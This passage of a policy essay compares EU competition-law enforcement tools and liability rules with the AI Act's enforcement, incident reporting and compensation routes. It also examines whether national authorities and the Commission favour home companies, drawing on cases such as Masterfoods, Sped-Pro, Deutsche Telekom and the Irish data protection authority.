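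The Commission can also send written observations to a court on its own initiative if consistent application of the rules requires it. National authorities can do the same in their own country's courts. Both need the court's permission to speak at a hearing.

Article 16 is stricter, because it forbids a national court to contradict a Commission decision on the same conduct. The rule comes from *Masterfoods*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2000. HB, Unilever's ice cream business in Ireland, lent shops freezers on condition that they stocked them only with HB products. Mars, which traded there as Masterfoods, wanted space in the same freezers. The Irish High Court sided with HB in 1992, but the Commission decided in 1998 that HB's condition broke the competition rules.

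HB challenged the Commission's decision in the EU courts while Mars's appeal was before the Irish Supreme Court. The Court of Justice held that the Irish judges could not contradict the Commission, even though an Irish court had ruled first. They should normally wait for the outcome of HB's challenge or ask the Court of Justice whether the decision was valid. Article 16 also requires courts to avoid conflicts with a decision the Commission is still preparing.

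The AI Act appears to have no equivalent of either article, although the Digital Markets Act does. Better Regulation's *Article 39 Cooperation with national courts* shows how closely that law copies the Article 15 tools. *Masterfoods* rested partly on the member states' general duty to cooperate with the EU, so a national court probably couldn't contradict a Commission decision under the AI Act either. But national authorities supervise the ambulance software, and *Masterfoods* does not make their findings binding on anyone.

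A judge in Graz who is unsure what the AI Act requires can ask the Court of Justice. The answer would probably take more than a year, but it would guide courts and authorities in every member state, which no national authority's decision can do.

### How often courts use these tools

In the Regulation's first five years, the Commission gave fewer than 20 opinions to national courts and intervened on its own initiative in two cases. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2024* (2025) cites the evaluation's finding that these tools "may not have been widely used" but had helped courts apply the law consistently. It says the Commission used both tools in 2024 but gives no numbers.

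Between May 2004 and April 2021, national courts published at least 5,707 judgments on appeals against competition authorities' decisions, some of them under national law alone. The Commission took part in a tiny share of these cases. In many judgments, the courts paid little attention to how EU and national law fit together, so judges may have needed help even though Article 15 was rarely used.

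Member states must send the Commission every written judgment that applies Article 101 or 102. Compliance was patchy when the Commission reviewed the Regulation in 2009, and there appears to be no public figure for the share of judgments they send today. An AI network would need to share judgments more reliably. If a court in Graz found that the ambulance software misunderstood slurred speech, the authority responsible for similar software in Bolzano should hear of it without searching Austrian case law.

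### From a fine to compensation

The Damages Directive of 2014 lets people who overpaid because of a cartel rely on a competition authority's decision when they sue for damages. Once the Dutch decision against the stairlift makers is final, a Dutch court must treat the infringement as proven. A care home in Utrecht then has to show how much it overpaid, but the court presumes that the cartel caused harm. In a Belgian court, the Dutch decision is at least initial evidence of the infringement, and the companies can try to rebut it.

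Two 2025 rulings made such claims easier, according to the European Commission. In *Nissan Iberia*, the Court of Justice held that the time limit for a claim based on a national authority's decision cannot start until that decision can no longer be appealed. The other ruling, in a case about German sawmills, concerned companies that had handed their claims to a single firm so that it could sue for all of them. Under that ruling, national law cannot prevent this if the claimants have no other way to combine their claims and suing alone would be impossible or excessively difficult.

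Damages actions have increased significantly since 2014. The Commission ordered a study of them in 2024, which was still under way in May 2026.

The directive also protects companies that confess, since few would do so if their confession became the main evidence against them. A court may never order anyone to disclose a leniency statement to a claimant. Papers that a company wrote for the investigation, such as answers to the authority's questions, become available after the authority closes its case. Claimants can ask at any time for documents that exist independently of the investigation, such as emails between sales managers.

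In October 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law allows a competition authority to pass a leniency statement to criminal prosecutors if this doesn't endanger the leniency programme, but that injured parties cannot get the statement from the prosecutors' file. They may be able to get the documents that the company supplied to explain or prove its statement, because the protection does not cover them.

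### What people harmed by AI can use

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Formal complainants in competition law have a stronger position because they can challenge in court a Commission decision rejecting their complaint. The Commission adopted eight such decisions in 2025. Data protection law goes further still, with a right to sue an inactive authority and a right to compensation from the company, neither of which the AI Act provides.

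Her best claim is under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. She must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless.

The company holds most of the evidence. If the claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form she can understand. The court presumes that the software was defective if the company disobeys, or if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court can also presume them. The company can rebut each presumption.

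The presumption about safety rules may be of little use for AI at first, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements won't apply to most systems already on sale. A court would also consider an authority's order to withdraw the software, but the order would not prove the defect in the way that a final cartel decision proves an infringement.

These rules depend on national laws, and many governments were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Twelve other states had drafts, seven (including Austria) were at an earlier stage, and five had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to pass their laws in the autumn, so the number of states with laws in place in December is probably higher.

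If a country misses the deadline, its judges must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant cannot enforce the directive itself against a company. National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe when proof is too difficult in less demanding terms, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there than in Austria.

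The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not the loss of a job opportunity. The women ranked lower by the recruitment software from Vilnius would mainly have to sue employers under equality law, which requires an employer to disprove discrimination once the facts suggest it. To win a case against the software company, they would usually have to prove fault under national law.

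The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order evidence from AI providers and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have simplified.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance had attacked EU regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

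IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have fragmented the rules across member states. This objection is odd, because without the directive, fault-based claims depend even more on 27 national laws.

Consumer organisations can also bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act. These suit cases such as a chatbot error that costs a million people €20 each, because hardly anyone would sue alone over that sum. LexisNexis' *EU competition round-up* (2025) summarises a ruling on Apple's App Store, which confirmed that Dutch courts can hear competition claims that foundations bring for large groups of users. But representative actions enforce rights that people already have, and the AI Act does not give them a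 right to damages. The EU rules on these actions are also meant to protect consumers, so they may not cover job applicants.

### When an incident report becomes evidence

Suppose the company writes in its report on the stroke that its engineers had removed recordings of slurred speech from the training data because the recordings lowered the software's accuracy scores. An authority could use that sentence to warn Bolzano within a day, and the woman's lawyer would also want to read it.

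Article 78 requires the authority to keep the report confidential, but it does not protect the company's own copy. Under the new product liability rules, a court could probably order the company to disclose that copy, with safeguards for trade secrets. The Code of Practice provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not cover the ambulance software, and even if it did, a judge could still read what the engineers did.

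A careful lawyer would therefore cut the sentence and write that the software "produced an unexpected ranking" and that the company is still investigating the cause, since the first report may be incomplete. The AI Act sets a specific fine for misleading an authority only when the company is responding to the authority's request, so officials should send precise questions soon after the report arrives.

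There is little evidence yet of how companies will behave, but their lawyers are already preparing for more disclosure. Reed Smith advises companies to locate their records on design, testing and software updates, and to protect privileged legal analysis. It warns that many member states don't treat advice from in-house lawyers as privileged.

Even if the report were vague, the court could also order the company to produce the training records and the logs of the call. A vague report helps the company most if nobody asks for these records. The woman may never learn that software ranked her call, in which case she would have no reason to sue its maker.

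### Could incident reports have the leniency shield?

AI providers must report serious incidents anyway, so a shield for those reports would be worthwhile only if it made them more candid. A shield makes more sense for voluntary reports of near misses.

Keeping the whole incident report secret would also hurt injured people more than keeping leniency statements secret hurts cartel victims. A care home that cannot read the leniency statement still has a public decision that describes the cartel and binds the court, and it can ask for the emails. Many AI incidents will end with a software update and no decision, so secrecy might deprive the woman in Graz of the only document that connects her call to the fault.

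A narrower shield would cover the company's analysis of the cause and any voluntary reports of near misses. The facts would stay open to disclosure, including the software version, what the software did and when, logs, and test results. American law makes a similar distinction for air crashes. The official investigators' conclusions about the cause cannot be used in a damages claim, but their factual findings can.

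Even this would deprive some claimants of useful evidence. If the company had reported the earlier call about chest pain, the report could show that it already knew its software misunderstood some callers. The woman doesn't need to prove this under the Product Liability Directive, so she would lose little. She would lose more if the company argued, where national law allows, that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, so a company that uses this defence should lose the shield. The women suing the company in Vilnius are worse off, because they may have to prove fault, and a report showing what the company knew could decide their case.

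Austria probably could not create such a shield alone for product liability claims, because the directive generally forbids member states to set stricter or looser rules. EU legislators would have to create it. In return, they could help injured people by requiring the provider or the ambulance service to tell the woman that software played a part in her case, and by making an authority's final finding that the software breached the AI Act binding on courts in the same country, as in competition law.

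## When national authorities protect home companies

Suppose pausing the recruitment software from Vilnius for a month would cost the company €10 million in sales, while leaving it on the market would cost women in eight other countries €40 million in lost wages. The pause is clearly worthwhile for the EU as a whole, but Lithuania would lose from it, because the company employs people and pays taxes there and the affected women all live elsewhere. The government may also be proud of the company and treat it as a national champion, whose success is a national interest.

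Officials at the Lithuanian authority might pause the software anyway, because they have a professional reputation to protect and may need Spain's help with their next case. The government's interest matters only if it influences their decisions, which it can do in several ways.

| Route | What it could look like in Vilnius | What other authorities would see |
|---|---|---|
| Government orders | A minister tells the authority to close the case | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
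| Appointments and budgets | The government picks a sympathetic head or won't pay for software testers | An announcement with an innocent explanation |
| Slow cases | Officials send the company another round of questions every few months | An open investigation |
| Narrow readings of the law | The authority accepts that software can't discriminate if it never sees an applicant's sex | A decision they can criticise |
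| Lobbying over the rules | Lithuania asks for an exemption for small software companies | A negotiating position |

A slow case is especially hard to interpret, because an official in Madrid cannot tell whether an investigation in another member state is slow because a minister has delayed it or because it has too few staff.

Companies can also influence officials without the government's help. *Antitrust, Regulatory Capture and Economic Integration* (Mariniello, Neven and Padilla, 2015) describes companies that hint at well-paid future jobs for officials, or display knowledge that officials cannot challenge. According to the paper, such influence is more likely where a law has several goals and authorities don't have to give detailed reasons. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but also to promote the use of AI and support innovation. An official who wants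 to treat a local company leniently can cite the last two goals.

### Competition law

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2017) for the ECN+ Directive gives the clearest accounts of interference, describing three cases without naming the countries. In one, a parliamentary committee discussed an open investigation with the competition authority while the investigated company's representatives were present. The committee's chair then proposed a much lower maximum fine for certain infringements. Parliament passed the change, but the president's veto stopped it.

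In another country, companies pressured members of parliament and the ministry above the competition authority, and the authority had to stop collecting the largest fines it had ever imposed. In the third, officials investigated the authority's own enforcement work, including a decision that a court had upheld. At the time, only ten member states expressly prohibited their competition authorities from taking instructions.

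The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, and outsiders can't check its examples because the countries aren't named. The examples also don't mention harm to people abroad. They are good evidence that politicians sometimes interfere on behalf of businesses, but not that they do so more readily when the people harmed are foreigners.

#### A complaint about a state railway company

Sped-Pro, a Polish freight forwarder, used trains run by PKP Cargo, a company controlled by the Polish state. In November 2016 Sped-Pro complained to the Commission that PKP Cargo was abusing its dominant position by refusing it a multi-year contract on market terms. The Commission rejected the complaint in August 2019 because it thought the Polish competition authority was best placed to handle it.

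Sped-Pro had argued that it couldn't expect fair treatment in Poland. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-791/19 Sped-Pro v Commission* (2022), Sped-Pro alleged that the authority's president depended on the government and that the authority had been lenient towards PKP Cargo. It added that the Public Prosecutor General had challenged the authority's decisions about PKP Cargo, and that Polish courts were not independent enough to correct the authority's failings.

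The Commission had assessed this with a two-step test taken from cases about European arrest warrants. The first step is to determine whether general problems with the independence of a country's courts create a real risk of an unfair hearing. The second is to determine whether the particular complainant runs that risk. The General Court approved the test but annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had called Sped-Pro's evidence unsubstantiated without examining it piece by piece.

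Cseres and Hwija, in *Sped-Pro*, note that the General Court had never before directly linked systemic problems in a member state's legal order to its competition authority's ability to enforce EU law. But the judges did not find that the Polish authority was biased. They even agreed with the Commission that, doubts about its independence aside, the authority was best placed to handle the case because it knew the Polish rail market.

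*Poland*, published by PYMNTS, reports that the authority had also fined PKP Cargo €3.3 million for abusing its dominance, in an earlier case that ran from 2006 to 2015. The authority reduced the fine partly because the case had taken so long. The delay could mean that the authority was honest but overworked, or that it was reluctant to act.

The judgment has been of little practical use to Sped-Pro so far. In February 2026, more than nine years after filing its complaint, the company went back to the General Court to challenge the Commission's rejection of it. Sped-Pro argues that the long procedure affected the outcome and could leave the company too late to claim damages, according to MLex's *Sped-Pro's pleas against rejected antitrust complaint published by EU court* (2026).

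If the AI Office could take a case from the Lithuanian authority only after examining that authority's independence, the software would be obsolete before the office had finished. A missed deadline would be a more practical trigger for a takeover power, because it is much easier to establish and doesn't require anyone to accuse another government of bad faith.

#### Telecoms prices that regulators had approved

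In 1998 Deutsche Telekom began charging rival phone companies more for access to its lines than it charged its own customers for the finished service. An equally efficient rival could match its retail prices only at a loss. The German telecoms regulator had set the access prices, and the German state was the company's largest shareholder.

The Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million in 2003. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine in *Judgment in Case C-280/08 P Deutsche Telekom AG v Commission* (2010) because the company could have adjusted its retail prices. The court added that the German regulator might also have broken EU law, in which case the Commission could have taken Germany to court. A lower court had already found that the regulator either ignored the competition rules or misapplied them, as Gibson Dunn (2008) explains.

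Telefónica made a similar argument after the Commission fined it about €152 million in 2007 over its broadband prices in Spain, and it also lost. Approval from a national regulator is therefore a poor defence. *The "Regulatory Authority Dixit" Defence* (2014) describes one exception. Authorities cannot fine a company for conduct that national law required, though they can if the law only encouraged it. A government that wanted to protect a company this way would have to pass a public law requiring the conduct.

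It is less certain that the German regulator meant to protect Deutsche Telekom. O'Donoghue, a barrister, argues that there would almost certainly have been no infringement if Germany had adjusted the tariffs as the law required, and considers the fine unfair. Governments often keep line rental low because voters like it. The regulator may have meant to protect households from higher bills and helped Deutsche Telekom by accident.

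#### Authorities that acted against their own incumbents

National authorities have also acted against home companies. The French competition authority fined Orange, in which the French state holds a large stake, €350 million in 2015. In 2022 it fined the electricity company EDF, then more than 80% state-owned, €300 million. In 2002 the German authority prohibited the energy company E.ON from taking over Ruhrgas, a gas supplier. To approve the takeover, the economics ministry had to overrule the authority publicly. Mariniello and colleagues describe the approval as an attempt to create a national champion.

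But the customers who paid too much for French broadband or electricity were mostly French, and they vote, so a national authority that protects them from a powerful company is not acting against its country's interest. It is harder to know what the same authority would do if all the customers lived in Spain.

The ECN rarely tests whether a national authority would protect a home company when all the harm is abroad, because it generally gives a case to an authority in a country where the conduct has its effects. Competition law therefore offers little evidence on situations like the one in Vilnius, where the company is in one country and all the harm is in others. The ECN's way of allocating cases generally avoids this situation, which is a reason to prefer it to any rule that gives the lead to the home authority.

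Statistical evidence on national authorities is also thin. Mariniello and colleagues cite a study of 22 major attempted cross-border takeovers in the EU between 1999 and 2014 in which the buyer's nationality prompted a government to intervene. In 14 of them, economic worries unrelated to consumers, such as job cuts, played a significant part in the outcome. Most of the deals that raised such worries never went ahead. The sample includes only deals in which a government intervened, so it can't show how often governments intervene, and it doesn't measure how competition authorities behave.

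No one appears to have compared how national competition authorities treat domestic and foreign companies in otherwise similar cases. Such a comparison would be difficult because authorities rarely disclose which cases they decide not to open.

### The Irish data protection authority

Data protection is a closer match for Vilnius, because the one-stop shop makes a company's home authority responsible for its users across the EU. Ireland's authority is the most important of these. heise online's *Ireland* notes that Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok all have their EU headquarters there. None of them is Irish, but they employ many people in Ireland, and a few multinationals pay a large share of its corporate tax. A government can therefore have a strong interest in a company it neither owns nor regards as local.

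*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, which found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland's data protection authority remained unresolved. The authority receives a fifth of all complaints that data protection authorities refer to each other, so the backlog could reflect its workload. Its 2021 budget rose by €2 million, but one Irish academic had called its underfunding "indefensible". Critics may see the underfunding as a way of protecting technology companies, though governments also underfund authorities without intending to weaken them.

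The WhatsApp case is better evidence of the Irish authority's judgement, because other authorities reviewed the same file. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how WhatsApp used their data. Eight other authorities objected, including those of France, Germany and the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board told the Irish authority to raise the fine, and in September 2021 the Irish authority announced a fine of €225 million.

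Pinsent Masons reports that €90 million of the fine was for an infringement the Board had added. Without it, the fine would still have been €135 million, more than two and a half times the top of Ireland's original range. The two sides had the same evidence, so the difference must come from how each read the rules or judged what was proportionate, not from slow work or a lack of staff.

This happened again on a larger scale in 2023, when the Irish authority proposed to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but not to fine it. The Board insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

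The authority's defence is reasonable in parts. In the Meta case, it argued that a fine on top of the order would be disproportionate, and only four of the other authorities had objected to its draft. Its decisions also have to survive appeals by companies with excellent lawyers. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* describes its investigation as lengthy and comprehensive. A smaller fine after careful work may achieve more than a large one that a court annuls. The authority has since fined LinkedIn €310 million and TikTok €530 million. Its fines now total more than those of any other EU authority, although it also supervises more of the largest companies.

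Not every home authority needed pressure to act. Cullen International's *Fines against big tech companies for data protection infringements in Europe* (2021) ranked Luxembourg ahead of Ireland and France at the time, with €746 million in fines. The whole amount came from one fine on Amazon, which has its European headquarters in Luxembourg and is one of the country's larger employers. A country's size and dependence on one company evidently don't determine what its authority will do.

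Some American critics make the opposite complaint, that Europe singles out American companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *Europe's GDPR Fines Against US Firms Are Unfair and Disproportionate* (2025) reports that Australian companies had paid only €15,000 in data protection fines and Indian companies €1,000. The comparison would be more persuasive if it accounted for how many Europeans use each country's services. Ireland could be lenient towards American companies while other authorities are harsh, which would fit the disagreement over WhatsApp.

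#### A commissioner from the industry

In autumn 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former head of public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of the three commissioners who run its data protection authority. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the appointment process lacked safeguards for independence and impartiality, according to The Irish Times' *ICCL submits complaint to European Commission over appointment of Niamh Sweeney* (2025). A European Commission spokesperson had said that it was "not empowered to take action with respect to those appointments", RTÉ reported.

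The Irish justice department said it was "fully satisfied" with Niamh Sweeney's appointment, which followed a competition run by the state's recruitment service. Sweeney called some scrutiny appropriate and said the law requires both the government and the commissioners to protect the authority's impartiality (see IAPP's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*). There appears to be no public evidence that her appointment has changed any of the authority's decisions.

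AI authorities will face the same difficulty more often. Most people who understand how large AI systems work learned it at the companies that build them, so an authority that refused to hire any of them would have trouble questioning a provider's engineers. It makes more sense to hire them but keep them off cases about their former employers for a few years.

### National interests in AI

The best-documented example of national interests in AI concerns how the rules were written rather than how they are enforced. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had warned that strict rules would hold them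 back. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The Act imposes binding duties on developers of all general-purpose models, but the heaviest apply only to models with systemic risk, and developers who openly release less powerful models are exempt from some of the others. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had listened to Mistral's arguments about European independence. Later that year, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models.

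Protection for two companies does not fully explain this position, since Italy took it too and had no developer of similar prominence. Codes of conduct would also have helped OpenAI and Google at least as much as Mistral. The looser rules a government lobbies for usually apply to every company, whereas an authority that drops a case helps only the company concerned.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, signed a letter calling for a two-year pause in important parts of the Act. The Commission said there would be no pause, but that November it proposed one for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus made law. The letter was only one of several influences, since technical standards and many national authorities were behind schedule.

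Governments that missed the deadline for having their authorities in place ended up helping their own companies, because the absence of those authorities helped justify the postponement. There is no sign that any government planned this, but it gives governments an incentive to be late. If authorities are late again before December 2027, legislators should be less willing to accept that as a reason for another postponement.

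#### Where home bias could affect enforcement

Most leading developers of general-purpose models are American or Chinese, and the AI Office supervises them. A French authority could not drop an AI Act case against Mistral's models, because it has no power to open one. National authorities will mostly deal with companies that build products on other people's models, such as the ones in Vilnius, Tallinn and Brno. Europe has thousands of these companies, and even a little-known software company with 300 staff can matter a great deal to a small country or to one region of a large one.

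A national authority is at least as likely to protect organisations that use AI as the companies that supply it. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans, the bank may be much more important to its government than the software company is. The user may even be part of the state. In its 2017 assessment, the European Commission saw a "genuine risk of influence" where an authority investigates state-owned companies or the activities of state bodies. An investigation into a public employment office that used faulty software to cut people's benefits would be one such case, though the harm would mainly affect people in that country.

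Authorities could also be too strict with foreign companies. The Italian data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, almost two years after its order against OpenAI. These cases don't prove bias, because most companies behind popular chatbots are foreign, as these two are. A better test would be whether the authority reacted as quickly to similar faults in an Italian product.

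The AI Act can't provide such a test until its main high-risk rules start to apply. The closest evidence is a study of national implementation by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, who conclude that member states adjust their enforcement efforts to "domestic political priorities rather than legal obligations". This suggests that enforcement will be uneven, but it doesn't show that authorities will protect home companies, because a government can also neglect AI supervision when voters care more about housing.

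### How well the law protects each authority

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Articles 4 and 5 of the ECN+ Directive are much more detailed, as Competition Policy International's *EU News Column* (2019) summarises.

| | Competition authorities (ECN+ Directive) | AI authorities (Article 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Officials may not take them from anyone in individual cases | No express ban |
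| Dismissal | Not for doing the job properly, and only on grounds set in advance | No rule |
| Appointment | Clear and transparent procedure, set in advance | No rule |
| Leaving for industry | A period in which former officials stay out of cases that could cause a conflict | A general duty to avoid conduct incompatible with the job |
| Priorities | The authority can choose its own | No rule |
| Resources | Enough staff and money, and freedom to decide how to spend the budget | Adequate resources, and staff who understand AI, data and fundamental rights |

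The AI Act is more precise than the EU competition rules only about the expertise that staff need. A Lithuanian minister who told a competition authority to close a case would clearly break the competition rules' ban on instructions. Under the AI Act, officials given the same order would have to argue that it conflicts with the requirement to act "independently".

In data protection cases, the Court of Justice has held that a public body's independence normally means it can act completely freely, without instructions or pressure. A court could read Article 70 of the AI Act the same way. But data protection law requires "complete independence", a phrase Article 70 doesn't use, and many AI authorities are units inside ministries, where instructions are a normal part of the job. If legislators had wanted to end that practice, they would probably have said so.

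The Act is stricter about who supervises some of the state's own uses of AI. For high-risk systems used by police, border authorities and courts, member states generally have to appoint the data protection authority or another body that meets the same standards of independence. Legislators evidently saw that an interior ministry shouldn't supervise its own police. They didn't extend this rule to exam software bought by an education ministry or to AI that an employment office uses for benefits.

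Copying the ECN+ Directive would be a sensible improvement, but it wouldn't be enough. The directive keeps former officials out of certain cases for a period after they leave an authority, but this rule doesn't cover people who arrive from a company, so it would not have applied to the Irish appointment. The Irish authority also already has the complete independence that data protection law requires. WhatsApp's fine rose because of a vote by other authorities that had seen the draft.

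A vote of this kind can correct even a strict authority when the case involves a home company. In 2022 the French data protection authority proposed fining the French hotel group Accor €100,000. The Polish authority objected that the fine was too low, the Board largely agreed, and the French authority raised it to €600,000. No one had accused the French authority of taking orders, and the vote helped because the Board didn't have to find out why the first figure was low.

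AI authorities have a similar chance to object only when one of them has ordered a ban. If a home authority led the technical investigation for everyone, it should have to share its draft conclusions, even if it found nothing wrong. The other affected authorities could then contest them before the company put the software back on sale.

### Is the Commission any less biased?

Moving a case to the AI Office removes the influence of a single home country, but the office is part of the Commission, which has its own interests. It wants European AI companies to succeed, and it negotiates with governments that want their companies left alone.

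In theory, a common authority is likely to show less favouritism than a national one. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2018), in *How EU Markets Became More Competitive Than US Markets*, model politicians who like to influence regulators but also care about consumers. When two countries set up a joint regulator, each cares more about keeping the other from controlling it than about controlling it itself. French and German politicians might therefore agree on a strong regulator in Brussels even if both would prefer a weak one at home.

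Using international indicators of competition law and policy, they found the Commission's competition department more independent and more favourable to competition than any national regulator they examined. Countries with weak institutions gained the most from handing enforcement to the EU. The finding is relevant to the AI Office because the competition department is also part of the Commission, with a politician in charge. But the department has had decades of cases and court judgments to build a reputation, while the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026.

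The large studies of actual decisions concern the Commission too. *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, by Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, analysed more than 5,000 mergers reported to the Commission between 1990 and 2014. It found no evidence of systematic protectionism. If anything, the Commission was less likely to challenge a deal when the buyer came from outside the EU. Cremieux and Snyder (2016) found that in cartel cases the EU was more likely to fine European companies than American ones.

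ICLE calculated that since Regulation 1/2003 took effect, the Commission had fined American companies €10.91 billion for abuse of dominance and European ones €1.17 billion. ICLE attributes the gap to the Commission's focus on the technology sector, where the largest companies are American, and doesn't regard it as proof of protectionism. Similarly, if every company that the AI Office fines in its first five years is American, that will partly be because American companies sell most of the models.

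In 2019 the Commission also prohibited Siemens and Alstom from merging their rail businesses, although the German and French governments wanted a European company large enough to compete with China's.

Political pressure seems to have worked better in other cases. In 2014 the Commission allowed Telefónica to buy E-Plus, a rival German mobile network, on conditions that Mariniello and colleagues consider weak. Politicians in several countries had called for fewer and larger mobile companies. Fifty-nine US senators wrote to the Commission in 2009 to support Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems. The Commission cleared the deal two months later, but it may have done so because the evidence showed the deal was harmless. The delay to Google's fine in 2025 is clearer evidence that trade talks can affect the timing of a case, though they didn't prevent the fine.

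The criteria for mergers are also becoming broader. The Commission is revising its merger guidelines, and Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that they will explain how environmental "resilience" can help a deal win approval. Resilience may be a worthwhile goal, but every extra goal gives companies another argument for approval and makes it harder to tell whether officials have favoured one of them.

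AI policy already mixes such goals. At its November 2026 meeting, according to Uuk, the AI Board heard from the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI about encouraging companies to use the technology, then discussed market surveillance. The open letter that asked EU leaders for full enforcement also argued that enforcement would benefit European companies. That argument may help persuade governments, but OpenAI's lawyers could also quote it if the Commission fines OpenAI and takes no action against Mistral.

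Giving national authorities some power alongside the AI Office would limit this risk, but publishing how quickly authorities act would be an easier check. The Commission will be able to use the incident notifications it receives to compare each authority's speed in cases involving local and foreign companies. If it published those times, along with the AI Office's own times for European and American providers, outsiders could look for home bias in a way that nobody has managed for competition authorities.
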